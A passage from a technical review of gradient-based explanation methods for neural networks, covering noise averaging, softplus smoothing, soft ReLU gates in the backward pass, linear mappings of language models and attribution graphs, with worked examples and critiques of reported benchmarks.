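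In a second test, Bykov and colleagues explained a classifier of lung tissue images and compared the maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The AUC was 0.653 for the standard network, 0.664 for the average, 0.682 for the median and 0.720 for the 99th percentile. These values varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.17. They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where a missed tumour could do serious harm, and low ones to find the most reliable evidence. They note that all the results depend on how well the approximate posterior represents the uncertainty in the weights.

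### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Smoothing the activation function can have a similar effect to adding noise to the input, without sampling. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) proposed smoothing as a defence against attacks on explanations. They had altered images imperceptibly so that their explanation maps matched arbitrary targets, such as the map of a different image. In tests on 100 images per explanation method, the alterations never changed the predicted class and typically changed the network's outputs by about 0.001.

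For the defence, they replace every ReLU with

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

and explain the modified network. The derivative of softplus is sigmoid(βz), so each hard gate becomes a soft gate. The pre-activations in later layers also change, because the replacement affects the forward pass. The original network still makes the predictions.

For a single ReLU neuron with weight vector w, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient of softplus exactly equals the neuron's mean gradient under logistic noise. This noise closely resembles Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β in the pre-activation. They call this quantity the variance, but it is on the scale of a standard deviation. The equivalent noise in each input feature has a standard deviation of about 1.74/(β||w||), so the same β represents more input noise for neurons with shorter weight vectors.

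In the running example, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives each pre-activation a standard deviation of 0.141, which corresponds to β ≈ 12.3. The softplus gradient at (0.8, 0.7) is (−0.55, 2.55), close to the Gaussian average of (−0.52, 2.52).

The proof does not extend to deeper networks. Input noise moves all the pre-activations together, while softplus smooths each neuron separately, without accounting for the dependence between gates. If the extended network outputs softplus(z3) with the same β, its gradient is about (−0.37, 1.71), compared with a true average of (−0.15, 1.39). Dombrowski and colleagues found that softplus and SmoothGrad produced visually similar maps for deep networks and resisted manipulation about equally well. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

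A smaller β gives more stable explanations. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the second derivative of softplus, which is at most β/4, to bound how quickly explanations can change. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and this bound grows without limit. The paper gives a separate bound for ReLU networks, which implies that keeping the weights small during training makes explanations more robust.

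### Does the average explain the deployed network?

A common objection to all of these methods is that they explain a different network from the one that makes the predictions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* itself describes SmoothGrad as the gradient map of a different model. In the running example, the network's output is zero at (0.2, 0.5), and no small change in either feature affects it. With noise of 0.3, the mean gradient there is (−0.24, 0.72). Someone who read these scores as describing the network at this input would wrongly conclude that raising x2 slightly would raise the output.

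The averaging identity also supplies a reply, since the gradient of the smoothed network is the average of the deployed network's gradients at nearby inputs. If the recorded input is (0.2, 0.5) and the measurement error is 0.3, the true input may well lie in a region where x2 matters, and 0.72 is the average effect of a small change in x2. The average is then informative about the deployed network, provided the noise represents the actual uncertainty about the input.

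This reply does not cover noise chosen to make a map look clearer. It also does not cover NoiseGrad, which averages over altered networks, or softplus in deep networks, which matches no single distribution of input noise. These methods may still help find relevant parts of an image, but their faithfulness to the deployed network has to be tested separately.

The deployed system can also use the smooth function to make its predictions. The average gradient then explains them exactly, as it does for an ensemble that reports its average score. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) trains networks with softplus from the start, so there are no ReLUs to replace afterwards, but notes that ReLU networks typically learn faster. For a ReLU network already in use, the local affine map still correctly explains the prediction for the recorded input, and the noise-averaged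 gradient describes the network's average sensitivity over the inputs that might have produced the recording.

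## Softening ReLU gates in the backward pass

Replacing ReLU with softplus avoids SmoothGrad's repeated passes through the network but changes the forward pass. The method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026) keeps the forward pass unchanged and uses soft gates only in the backward pass, which carries an output score back to the input features.

### One backward pass with soft gates

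A pullback is an output direction carried back to input space through the linear operator that the network applies at a given input. An explanation of one class score uses the output direction u with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. The pullback is then C_Lᵀ u, where C_L is the weight matrix of the local affine map. In a ReLU network, this is the gradient of the class score.

A program computes it from the last layer to the first. At each affine layer it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, and at each ReLU it multiplies every entry by that neuron's gate. The soft pullback replaces the gate with

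Φ(z / τ)

where z is the pre-activation stored during the forward pass, Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and τ is a temperature that the user chooses. A neuron exactly at its switching point gets a soft gate of 0.5. The value is close to 1 if z is far above zero compared with τ, and close to 0 if z is far below. As τ shrinks to zero, the hard gates and the ordinary gradient return.

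In the running example at (0.8, 0.7), the stored pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.6, the default for ReLU, the soft gates are 0.798 and 0.566, and the soft pullback is

0.798 × (1, 1) − 2 × 0.566 × (1, −1) = (−0.33, 1.93)

The gradient is (−1, 3). The network's output stays at 0.3.

Max-pooling needs its own rule. An ordinary backward pass sends the whole signal to the largest entry in the pooling window. The soft rule gives entry i the share

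p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / (sum over j of exp(z_j / τ))

With the default temperature of 0.3, a window with the entries 0.5 and 0.1 sends 79% of the signal to the larger entry and 21% to the smaller. If windows overlap, an entry receives the sum of its shares from all of them. The formula gives the probability that entry i is the largest after independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, is added to each entry. The ReLU rule assumes Gaussian noise instead.

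To use the method in the software library PyTorch, a user replaces the network's ReLU and pooling modules with versions that have the same output but a different backward rule, then calls the usual gradient function. On one workstation, the method took 0.097 seconds for a batch of ten images with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, compared with 0.064 seconds for the plain gradient and 2.63 seconds for SmoothGrad.

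### The Gaussian argument

Satkiewicz and colleagues want to approximate the average pullback over inputs near x. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation near x is Gaussian with mean z, its value at x, and standard deviation σ. The neuron's gate is then open with probability Φ(z/σ), which is the soft gate with τ = σ. If all the gates are also independent, the average of a product of gates equals the product of their averages, so multiplying by the soft gate at every layer gives the average pullback.

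With one hidden layer, each route from a feature to the output passes through a single gate, so the result does not require the gates to be independent. In the example, input noise of 0.1 gives both pre-activations a standard deviation of 0.141. Setting τ to this value gives the noise-averaged gradient, (−0.52, 2.52). The default τ of 0.6 corresponds to noise of 0.42 in each feature.

As with β in softplus, a single τ corresponds to different amounts of input noise at different neurons. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w, the corresponding noise in each feature is τ/||w||. Both weight vectors in the example have length 1.41, but the neuron ReLU(x1 − 0.75) from earlier sections has a weight vector of length 1. If we added it to the network, τ = 0.141 would correspond to noise of 0.1 at the first two neurons and 0.141 at the third.

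Multiplying the second neuron's weights by 20 and dividing its output weight by 20 leaves the function unchanged but changes the soft gate, as it does the mixture model's posterior. With τ = 0.6, the soft gate rises from 0.566 to 0.9996, and the soft pullback moves from (−0.33, 1.93) to (−1.20, 2.80).

Batch normalization makes this less of a problem. It normalizes each pre-activation using its mean and standard deviation over the training data, then applies a learned scale and shift. Satkiewicz and colleagues make their argument for ReLUs that follow such a layer. But variation over a whole dataset differs from variation around one image. If a pre-activation has a standard deviation of about 1 over the training data, setting τ = 0.6 assumes that it varies more than half as much around a single image as it does over the entire dataset. Satkiewicz and colleagues chose the temperatures empirically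 and suggest that separate values for each layer or neuron might work better.

### When gates depend on each other

Independence fails even in very small networks. In ReLU(ReLU(z)), the second ReLU has no effect because its input is never negative. With z = 0.1 and noise of 0.141, both gates are on with probability 0.76, so the true mean gate is 0.76. The soft pullback multiplies the two soft gates and gets 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. With ten ReLUs in a row, it would get 0.06, although the function would be the same.

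Here the error is a common factor that leaves the ranking of features intact. In a network with several routes, the error can differ from one route to the next. Take the extended example network with the output ReLU(z3), where z3 = ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2) − 0.2. Under input noise of 0.1 at (0.8, 0.7), and with τ = 0.141, the routes through each first-layer neuron have these weights:

| Route | Probability that both gates are on | Product of soft gates |
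|---|---|---|
| Through neurons 1 and 3 | 0.621 | 0.760 |
| Through neurons 2 and 3 | 0.385 | 0.578 |

The second route is 50% too strong, because a larger z2 makes the third neuron less likely to be on. The soft pullback is (−0.40, 1.92), while the noise-averaged gradient is (−0.15, 1.39). Part of the error comes from the shared temperature, since z3 varies more than the first-layer pre-activations. Giving the third neuron its own temperature of 0.316 would change the score for x1 from −0.40 to −0.32, so most of the error comes from the dependence between gates.

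Unlike the noise-averaged gradient, the soft pullback in deeper networks is generally not the gradient of any function. In the gradient of a smooth function, the first entry must change with x2 at the same rate as the second entry changes with x1. For the soft pullback in the extended network at (0.8, 0.7), these rates are −0.1 and −2.2.

### PullbackAscent

PullbackAscent takes several steps through input space, each in the direction of the current soft pullback v:

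x_(t+1) = x_t + α v(x_t) / ||v(x_t)||

The explanation is the total change, x_K − x_0. The default is K = 5 steps of length α = 20, and the user can clip the final image to valid pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a path of length 100 changes each value by about 0.26 if the path is straight and changes all values equally. The explanation therefore combines directions from inputs some distance from the original image.

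In the running example with τ = 0.141, the first of two steps of length 0.1 goes from (0.8, 0.7) to about (0.78, 0.80), lowering x1. At this new point the second neuron is off, its soft gate has dropped to 0.45, and the soft pullback has become (0.10, 1.90), so the second step raises x1 slightly. The total change is (−0.015, 0.198). The score for x1 is nearly zero because the path crossed into a region where x1 has the opposite effect.

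The same procedure can push an image towards any class. Satkiewicz and colleagues altered photographs towards classes such as "mosque" and "mud turtle", and the altered images contain recognizable shapes. They count neurons that are off because several neurons may together represent one visual feature, with some of them just below their thresholds in a particular image. Soft gates keep part of those neurons' contributions to the explanation, which hard gates would remove entirely.

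### The hypothesis of a hidden linear model

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, called the method excitation pullbacks and gave a more ambitious reason for it. In the LessWrong forum post *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, Satkiewicz (2025) summarized the idea that deep networks may contain an implicitly linear model, which the modified backward pass may recover.

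The path formula explains what "linear" means here. Apart from the biases, a network's output is a sum over routes, and each route contributes

(product of its weights) × (product of its gates) × (value of its input feature)

The last two factors can be treated as a transformed input with one entry per route, so the output is a weighted sum of those entries. If the gates stopped changing during training, the transformation would be fixed and the network would be a kernel machine, a model that is linear after a fixed transformation of its inputs. Satkiewicz claimed that ReLU networks approximate a particular kernel machine as they train.

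On this account, gradients look noisy because the gates at one input reveal only a small part of the simpler model. A hard activation pattern assigns each route a product of one value per neuron, so the products form a rank-1 tensor. Satkiewicz argued that the network learns a transformation of higher rank. But the soft pullback also multiplies one value per neuron along each route, so its products form a rank-1 tensor too. An average over many activation patterns can have a higher rank, but the soft pullback equals such an average only if the gates are independent.

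The hypothesis is in an appendix of the latest text. It starts from the observation that softening gives relatively more weight to strong routes, which run mostly through neurons with high activation. In the running example with τ = 0.141, the barely active second neuron loses about a quarter of its weight and the first keeps almost all of it. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that strong routes mostly settle early in training, after which a noisy kernel machine could approximate how the network learns, but they leave this idea to future work. They also say their results strongly suggest that much of the network's computation follows the strong routes. That inference is weak, because the experiments measure explanations of trained networks and do not track routes during training.

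### Tests on ImageNet

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three pretrained networks: ResNet50, VGG11 and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). ResNet50 and VGG11 use ReLU, but PVT uses smooth activations and attention, so the argument about hard gates does not apply to it directly.

There were four pairs of methods. Each pair applied one procedure to the ordinary gradient and to the soft pullback: a single backward pass, five ascent steps, the noise averaging of SmoothGrad, or that of FusionGrad. Satkiewicz and colleagues scored the explanations on five measures:

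- Infidelity is the mean squared error when the explanation predicts how the class score changes after random values replace patches of the image. Lower is better.
- Focus uses mosaics made from several images. It is the share of positive relevance that falls on images of the class in question, so higher is better.
- Faithfulness Correlation compares the relevance of patches with the fall in the class score when grey replaces them. Higher is better.
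- Monotonicity Correlation compares the size of pixels' scores with how much the class score varies when random values replace those pixels. Higher is better.
- Max Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the explanation among several small changes to the image. Lower is better.

Each comparison uses the mean difference over the 1,000 images or mosaics and a 95% confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same data. If the interval includes zero, the direction of the difference is unclear.

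| Network | Pullback better | Pullback worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| VGG11 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| PVT | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 7 | 7 |

The pullback was better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two ReLU networks. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and a few improvements are tiny. On PVT, for example, PullbackAscent raised Focus by 0.004, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0069.

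The differences were large on ResNet50:

| Method | Infidelity | Focus | Max Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 0.58 | 1.27 |
| PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Five of the seven losses were in Monotonicity Correlation, two of them on VGG11 and three on PVT. The largest was 0.075, for the noise-averaged pullback on VGG11. The FusionGrad version of the pullback scored 0.039 lower in Faithfulness Correlation on ResNet50. On PVT, the plain soft pullback was slightly more sensitive to small changes than the gradient. PullbackAscent had no clear losses against gradient ascent on any network.

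### Rescaling before Infidelity

Infidelity depends on the overall size of an explanation's scores, which is often arbitrary. The appendix to the latest text states that the evaluation multiplies each explanation by the best possible constant before it computes the error. The running example shows how this works. Suppose the test sets one feature at a time to zero, starting from (0.8, 0.7):

| | Fall in output when x1 becomes 0 | Fall in output when x2 becomes 0 | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling |
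|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.3 | 1.9 | | |
| Gradient's prediction | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Soft pullback's prediction, τ = 0.6 | −0.27 | 1.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The best constant is 0.74 for the gradient and 1.31 for the soft pullback. The soft pullback scores better either way because both changes move the input into another region. If either feature changed by only 0.01, the gradient would predict the effect exactly, unlike the soft pullback. A gradient with high Infidelity can therefore still describe the network correctly at the input itself.

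Rescaling matters a great deal for PullbackAscent because its long steps produce large attribution scores. A February 2026 version of the paper reported tests on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With ResNet50, Infidelity was 65 for the soft pullback, 598 for the gradient, about 366,000 for PullbackAscent and about 7 billion for deconvolution, an older method. These values imply that the earlier evaluation did not rescale, because multiplying an explanation by zero would have left only the squared changes in the class score. In the latest results, PullbackAscent has a slightly lower Infidelity than the soft pullback. Rescaled Infidelity measures whether an explanation has the right direction, but not whether it has the right size.

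### Does smoothness explain the gains?

Smoothing alone can improve Max Sensitivity. As τ grows, every ReLU's soft gate approaches 0.5, so the soft pullback of a ReLU network without max-pooling becomes the same for every input.

Satkiewicz and colleagues varied τ for the ReLUs while keeping the other settings fixed. On ResNet50, the results for the soft pullback were:

| τ | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness Correlation | Max Sensitivity |
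|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.383 | 0.197 |
| 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.721 | 0.419 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.740 | 0.410 | 0.132 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.717 | 0.331 | 0.105 |

Max Sensitivity kept improving as the gates became softer, but the other measures improved at first and then worsened, so smoothness alone cannot explain all the scores. The February version described the method as stable for temperatures between 0.3 and 1, but the table shows that infidelity at 0.3 was four times as high as at the default.

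Softer max-pooling also accounts for part of the stability. Reducing its temperature from 0.3 to 0.01, which almost restores hard max-pooling, raised Max Sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.33 on ResNet50 and from 0.21 to 0.56 on VGG11. On VGG11 it also lowered Infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1, so softer pooling made the explanation more stable but worse at predicting the network's behaviour.

The pairs with noise averaging are a stronger test, since SmoothGrad has already smoothed the gradient. On ResNet50, the differences between pullback and gradient were:

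| Measure | Single backward pass | With SmoothGrad's averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | −77.3 | −58.8 |
| Focus | +0.112 | +0.073 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | +0.147 | −0.006 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | +0.144 | −0.013 |
| Max Sensitivity | −0.83 | −0.42 |

The advantage in the two correlations disappeared, which suggests that ordinary smoothing produced it. The advantages in Infidelity and Focus shrank but remained. They could reflect extra smoothing, because a pullback with noise averaging smooths twice. SmoothGrad with more noise might therefore narrow the gap. The paired differences also omit a comparison that matters in practice, between one soft pullback and SmoothGrad, which takes about 27 times as long to run.

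Satkiewicz and colleagues describe PullbackAscent's default step length of 20 as a compromise between staying close to the image, visual clarity and measured performance. On ResNet50, steps of length 5 gave a Focus of 0.773 and a Max Sensitivity of 0.179, compared with 0.726 and 0.244 for the default. Infidelity was almost the same.

### Biases and the missing constant

The soft pullback contains only weights, so it leaves out the constant of the local affine map, as the plain gradient does.

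Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that a bias mainly determines which gates are on and adds no direction of its own in input space. Biases still influence the soft gates, because the stored pre-activations include them. Batch normalization also makes many biases in the preceding layers redundant, although it introduces its own shift. For anyone who wants to track the constant term, they add an input that always equals 1 and collects the contributions from all the biases.

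This reply is reasonable for explaining which features matter. However, unlike hard gates, soft gates generally do not reproduce the output exactly, even with every bias included. In the example with τ = 0.6, the feature terms sum to 1.08 and the softened constant is −0.80, for a total of 0.29 instead of 0.3.

### Explanations for different classes

A useful explanation of one class should differ from an explanation of another. Satkiewicz and colleagues measure this with Random Logit, the correlation between the maps for the true class and a randomly chosen other class. Values near zero are better. PullbackAscent had a worse average than the soft pullback on all three networks, with 0.21 against 0.06 on ResNet50, 0.14 against 0.06 on VGG11 and 0.12 against 0.01 on PVT.

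These averages are hard to interpret because they must include negative correlations, which cancel positive ones. The paper defines the measure as the absolute value of the correlation, but the soft pullback's scores on ResNet50 have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.24. The root mean square, which can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation, avoids the cancellation. On ResNet50 it is 0.42 for the soft pullback and 0.28 for PullbackAscent, which reverses the order of the averages, and the same happens on the other two networks. PullbackAscent maps for different classes have a higher average correlation, but soft pullback maps typically have stronger correlations, whether positive or negative.

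The same calculation on the February results for ResNet50 gives 0.24 for the gradient and 0.39 for the soft pullback. Softening therefore seems to have made maps for different classes less distinct, which the near-zero averages don't show. Both methods did better than Guided Grad-CAM (0.53), an older method that combines a modified backward pass with a coarse map of class evidence. Deconvolution scored 1.00, so its maps did not depend on the class.

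### Sanity checks

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also change how a signal passes backwards through a ReLU. Both discard negative backward signals, which tends to produce clean pictures of edges and outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, so that it no longer recognized anything. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which relies on it, hardly changed and mostly showed the structure of the image.

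Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical cause for similar failures in several other modified backward rules. Those rules multiply matrices with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns almost every starting direction into the same final direction, so the explanation loses information about the later layers and the chosen class.

The soft pullback keeps negative weights and negative backward signals, so this argument does not apply to it directly, and its maps do vary with the class. But Satkiewicz and colleagues do not report a test with random weights. Such a test would take only seconds per network and would show how much of the maps' clear structure comes from what the network has learned.

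A reader raised a similar concern in the discussion under *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, noting that clear pictures had misled researchers about earlier saliency methods. Satkiewicz replied that the theory of the implicit linear model was meant to support the claim that the method is faithful. He added that five simple ascent steps, without further constraints, had already produced sensible features specific to both the image and the target class.

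The later experiments address the concern better than this reply does. The theory is now a hypothesis for future work, and the earlier methods also seemed to offer recognizable features. Infidelity tests predictions about the network's behaviour, and Focus tests predictions about the location of the evidence. The soft pullback did better than the gradient on both measures for all three networks. However, the method's developers produced these results, chose its settings and adapted some of the measures to images.

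## Smooth activations, attention and language models

A network has linear regions only if it is affine whenever its gates stay the same. Most current language models do not meet this condition. They are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token by a vector called its embedding, and pass these vectors through many layers to predict the next token. Their activation functions are smooth and so have no switching points. Each layer also contains normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its size, and attention, which mixes the vectors of different tokens using weights computed from those same vectors. Even a transformer with ReLU activations would generally have no exact linear regions, because normalization and attention make the function nonlinear even while the gates stay the same.

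A linear formula for the output at a single input is still possible, but it requires recording every input-dependent factor at that input and treating it as a constant.

### Two sets of weights for a smooth layer

Many language models use SiLU, or z × sigmoid(z), which is swish with η = 1, or a close relative. At a given input, sigmoid(z) is simply a number, so for a layer with pre-activations h,

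SiLU(h) = diag(sigmoid(h)) h

This has the same form as the ReLU formula, with soft gates on the diagonal, so the recursion for C_l and d_l still works. It gives a matrix and a constant that together reproduce the output exactly. Satkiewicz and colleagues define the pullback through this matrix.

In a ReLU network, the matrix is also the Jacobian, because the gates are constant inside a region. A SiLU gate changes with z, which adds a term to the derivative:

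sigmoid(z) + z × sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z))

At z = 0.1, the gate is 0.525 and the extra term is 0.025, so the derivative is 0.550. At z = −2, the gate and the derivative have opposite signs (0.119 and −0.091), because SiLU decreases as z rises towards −1.28.

If SiLU replaces ReLU in the running example, the output at (0.8, 0.7) is 0.206. Fixed gates and derivatives then give different formulas:

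| | Weights for x1 and x2 | Constant | Output from the formula | Change in output if x1 rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | | | 0.206 | −0.0036 |
| Fixed gates | −0.43 and 1.67 | −0.62 | 0.206 | −0.0043 |
| Derivatives | −0.36 and 1.84 | −0.74 | 0.260 | −0.0036 |

Fixed gates reproduce the output, while derivatives predict the effect of a small step. In a ReLU network, one set of weights does both.

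### Fixing normalization and attention

RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides a vector by its root mean square. For the input (0.8, 0.7), the root mean square is 0.752, and holding it constant turns the layer into multiplication by 1.33. Doubling both features leaves the layer's actual output unchanged, but this constant multiplication would double it. The layer's Jacobian correctly predicts no change. For the same reason, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives zero, so this product cannot reproduce the layer's output.

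Attention gives each relevant token a score and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which are linear functions of the vectors entering the layer. Fixing the weights therefore makes attention linear. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and values of 2 and −1. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.19. If an edit to the text swapped the scores but left the values alone, the output would become −0.19, but the formula with fixed weights would still give 1.19.

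Satkiewicz and colleagues do not soften these layers any further because their argument for soft gates assumes independence, which they consider less plausible with attention and normalization. The pullback for PVT, the image transformer in their experiments, is therefore close to a plain fixed-factor formula, but it still did better than the gradient in most comparisons.

### Reproducing a language model's output

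Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this approach to entire language models. The method fixes the denominator in every normalization layer, the nonlinear factor in every activation function and the attention weights. It does this with PyTorch's detach operation, which treats a value as a constant when computing derivatives but leaves the forward pass unchanged. The result is the detached Jacobian, a set of matrices J_i, one for each input token. If x_i is the embedding of token i, the model's output vector is

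y = sum over i of J_i x_i

There is no constant because the models' linear layers have no biases. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but the matrix's entries depend on the whole text.

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. In double precision, the relative error was below 10^(−13), while the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10^(−6) in single precision and 10^(−3) in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if it comes only from rounding.

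For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so a text of eight tokens produces about 75 million numbers. Golden summarized the matrices by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. A few pairs dominated each matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also to words with no clear connection to it.

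The same analysis works for individual layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were unintelligible in early layers, then corresponded to bridges in general, and later to places around San Francisco. Golden also used the matrices to steer models. In one trial, Golden applied a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the" and mixed the result into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B. The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the matrix carries information about the bridge, but the paper shows only one example for each of three models.

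### Why exact reproduction proves little

For any function and any non-zero input x with output y, the matrix y xᵀ / (x · x) maps x to y exactly. This matrix has rank one and contains no information about how the function works. Exactly reproducing an output, even with a simple matrix, is therefore weak evidence that a formula explains a model. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it combines the model's weights with the attention weights and gates computed for the input text.

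The weights assigned to the inputs depend on which factors are held fixed. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which multiplies SiLU of one weighted sum by another weighted sum. Suppose the sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the input is (0.8, 0.7). The output is SiLU(1.5) × 0.1 = 0.123. Golden fixes the SiLU factor, which gives weights of 1.23 for x1 and −1.23 for x2. Fixing the sigmoid inside SiLU and the second sum instead gives weights of 0.08 for both. Both formulas reproduce the output exactly, but x2's weight is negative in the first and positive in the second.

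Weights can also determine a prediction without being meaningful. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) built image classifiers that compute a weight for every pixel and sum the weighted pixels to make a prediction. One version classified accurately, but its weights located the relevant objects barely better than chance.

Golden calls the models pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear because each set of matrices is exact only for the text that produced it. Unlike a ReLU network's local formula, which correctly predicts every change up to the next boundary, the detached Jacobian can give the wrong rate of change even for the smallest step, because it ignores how the fixed factors would change with the input. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are tokens, so they never receive the embeddings in between. But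 replacing one word with another is a much larger step than those in the table above, and it can change every fixed factor that depends on that word. The matrices for the sentence about Marin therefore cannot reliably predict what the model would do if the sentence mentioned Oakland instead.

### Attribution graphs

Fixing attention and normalization also makes it possible to trace how one part of a model affects another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed such a method at Anthropic. It replaces the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain the activation functions, with features that are easier to interpret:

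1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run a prompt through the original model. Record the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the transcoder's errors.
3. Build a local replacement model that uses the features in place of MLP neurons, keeps the recorded attention weights and denominators fixed, and adds the errors back as constants. For this prompt, its internal activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.
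4. Draw a graph in which the edge from feature s to feature t has the value a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the linear paths from s to t.

Each feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from token embeddings and error terms. The features use JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 0.4 receives 1.2 from one source and −0.5 from another. Its pre-activation is 0.7, so it outputs 0.7. If the positive contribution fell to 0.6, the pre-activation would be 0.1 and the output would be zero.

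Because attention and normalization are fixed, the local replacement model is piecewise linear again. Each set of active features defines a linear region, although JumpReLU can make the output jump at a boundary. An attribution graph therefore describes one region of a simplified model.

Replacing MLP blocks with a transcoder simplifies the model substantially. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. When this transcoder replaced the MLP blocks without error correction, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts.

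### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues found that fixing attention made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the score for this answer. Attention probably selected that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph does not show this. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the correct year.

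The graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can be crucial. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional person, Michael Batkin. They also suggest looking for inactive features that would switch on if one active feature were removed. This would be similar to examining the regions neighbouring an input's own in a ReLU network.

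Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for openly available models. According to the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, the library computes the direct effects of non-zero features, so the graphs still omit inactive features as causes.

### Perturbation tests

To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and measured the effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features represent the final digit of 36. Reversing the sign of these features changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the tens digit the same. This fits the graph, which had shown separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum.

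In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graphs in turn. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. They note that direct effects are almost certain to match the graph when attention is fixed, because those effects are linear by construction. Effects that pass through several features are a more demanding test.

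Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, so even the best rescaling of the predicted effect would leave about 36% of the squared length of the actual effect unexplained. The errors grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are partly responsible.

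Attention stayed fixed in both models during these comparisons, so the tests measure how well the graphs predict the effects of a change when attention does not respond to it. The errors could be larger when attention does respond.

### Probabilities for fixed quantities

Golden fixes each attention weight and denominator at the one value recorded for a text, and so do Ameisen and colleagues. Neither method estimates how likely those values are to change. The nearest equivalent in *Circuit Tracing* is an average over many texts. If feature i has a direct weight V on feature j, its expected residual attribution is

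V × E[a_i × (1 if j is active, otherwise 0)]

Here E is the average over the data and a_i is the activation of feature i. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice, and the average gives these pairs a score of zero. But it also gives a score of zero when feature i always prevents feature j from becoming active, even though that weight matters. The average also leaves out effects that pass through attention.

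This average describes a dataset, like the on-rates in the Bernoulli Gated Linear Network, so it does not show whether a feature would stay active if someone reworded a particular prompt.

Researchers have tested region uncertainty mainly on small networks and image classifiers. Applying the idea to language models would require a different model of noise. Gaussian noise produces embeddings that correspond to no token, so a set of plausible rewordings would be more realistic. Attention weights also vary continuously, so each would need a distribution over values instead of a ReLU's single probability of being on.
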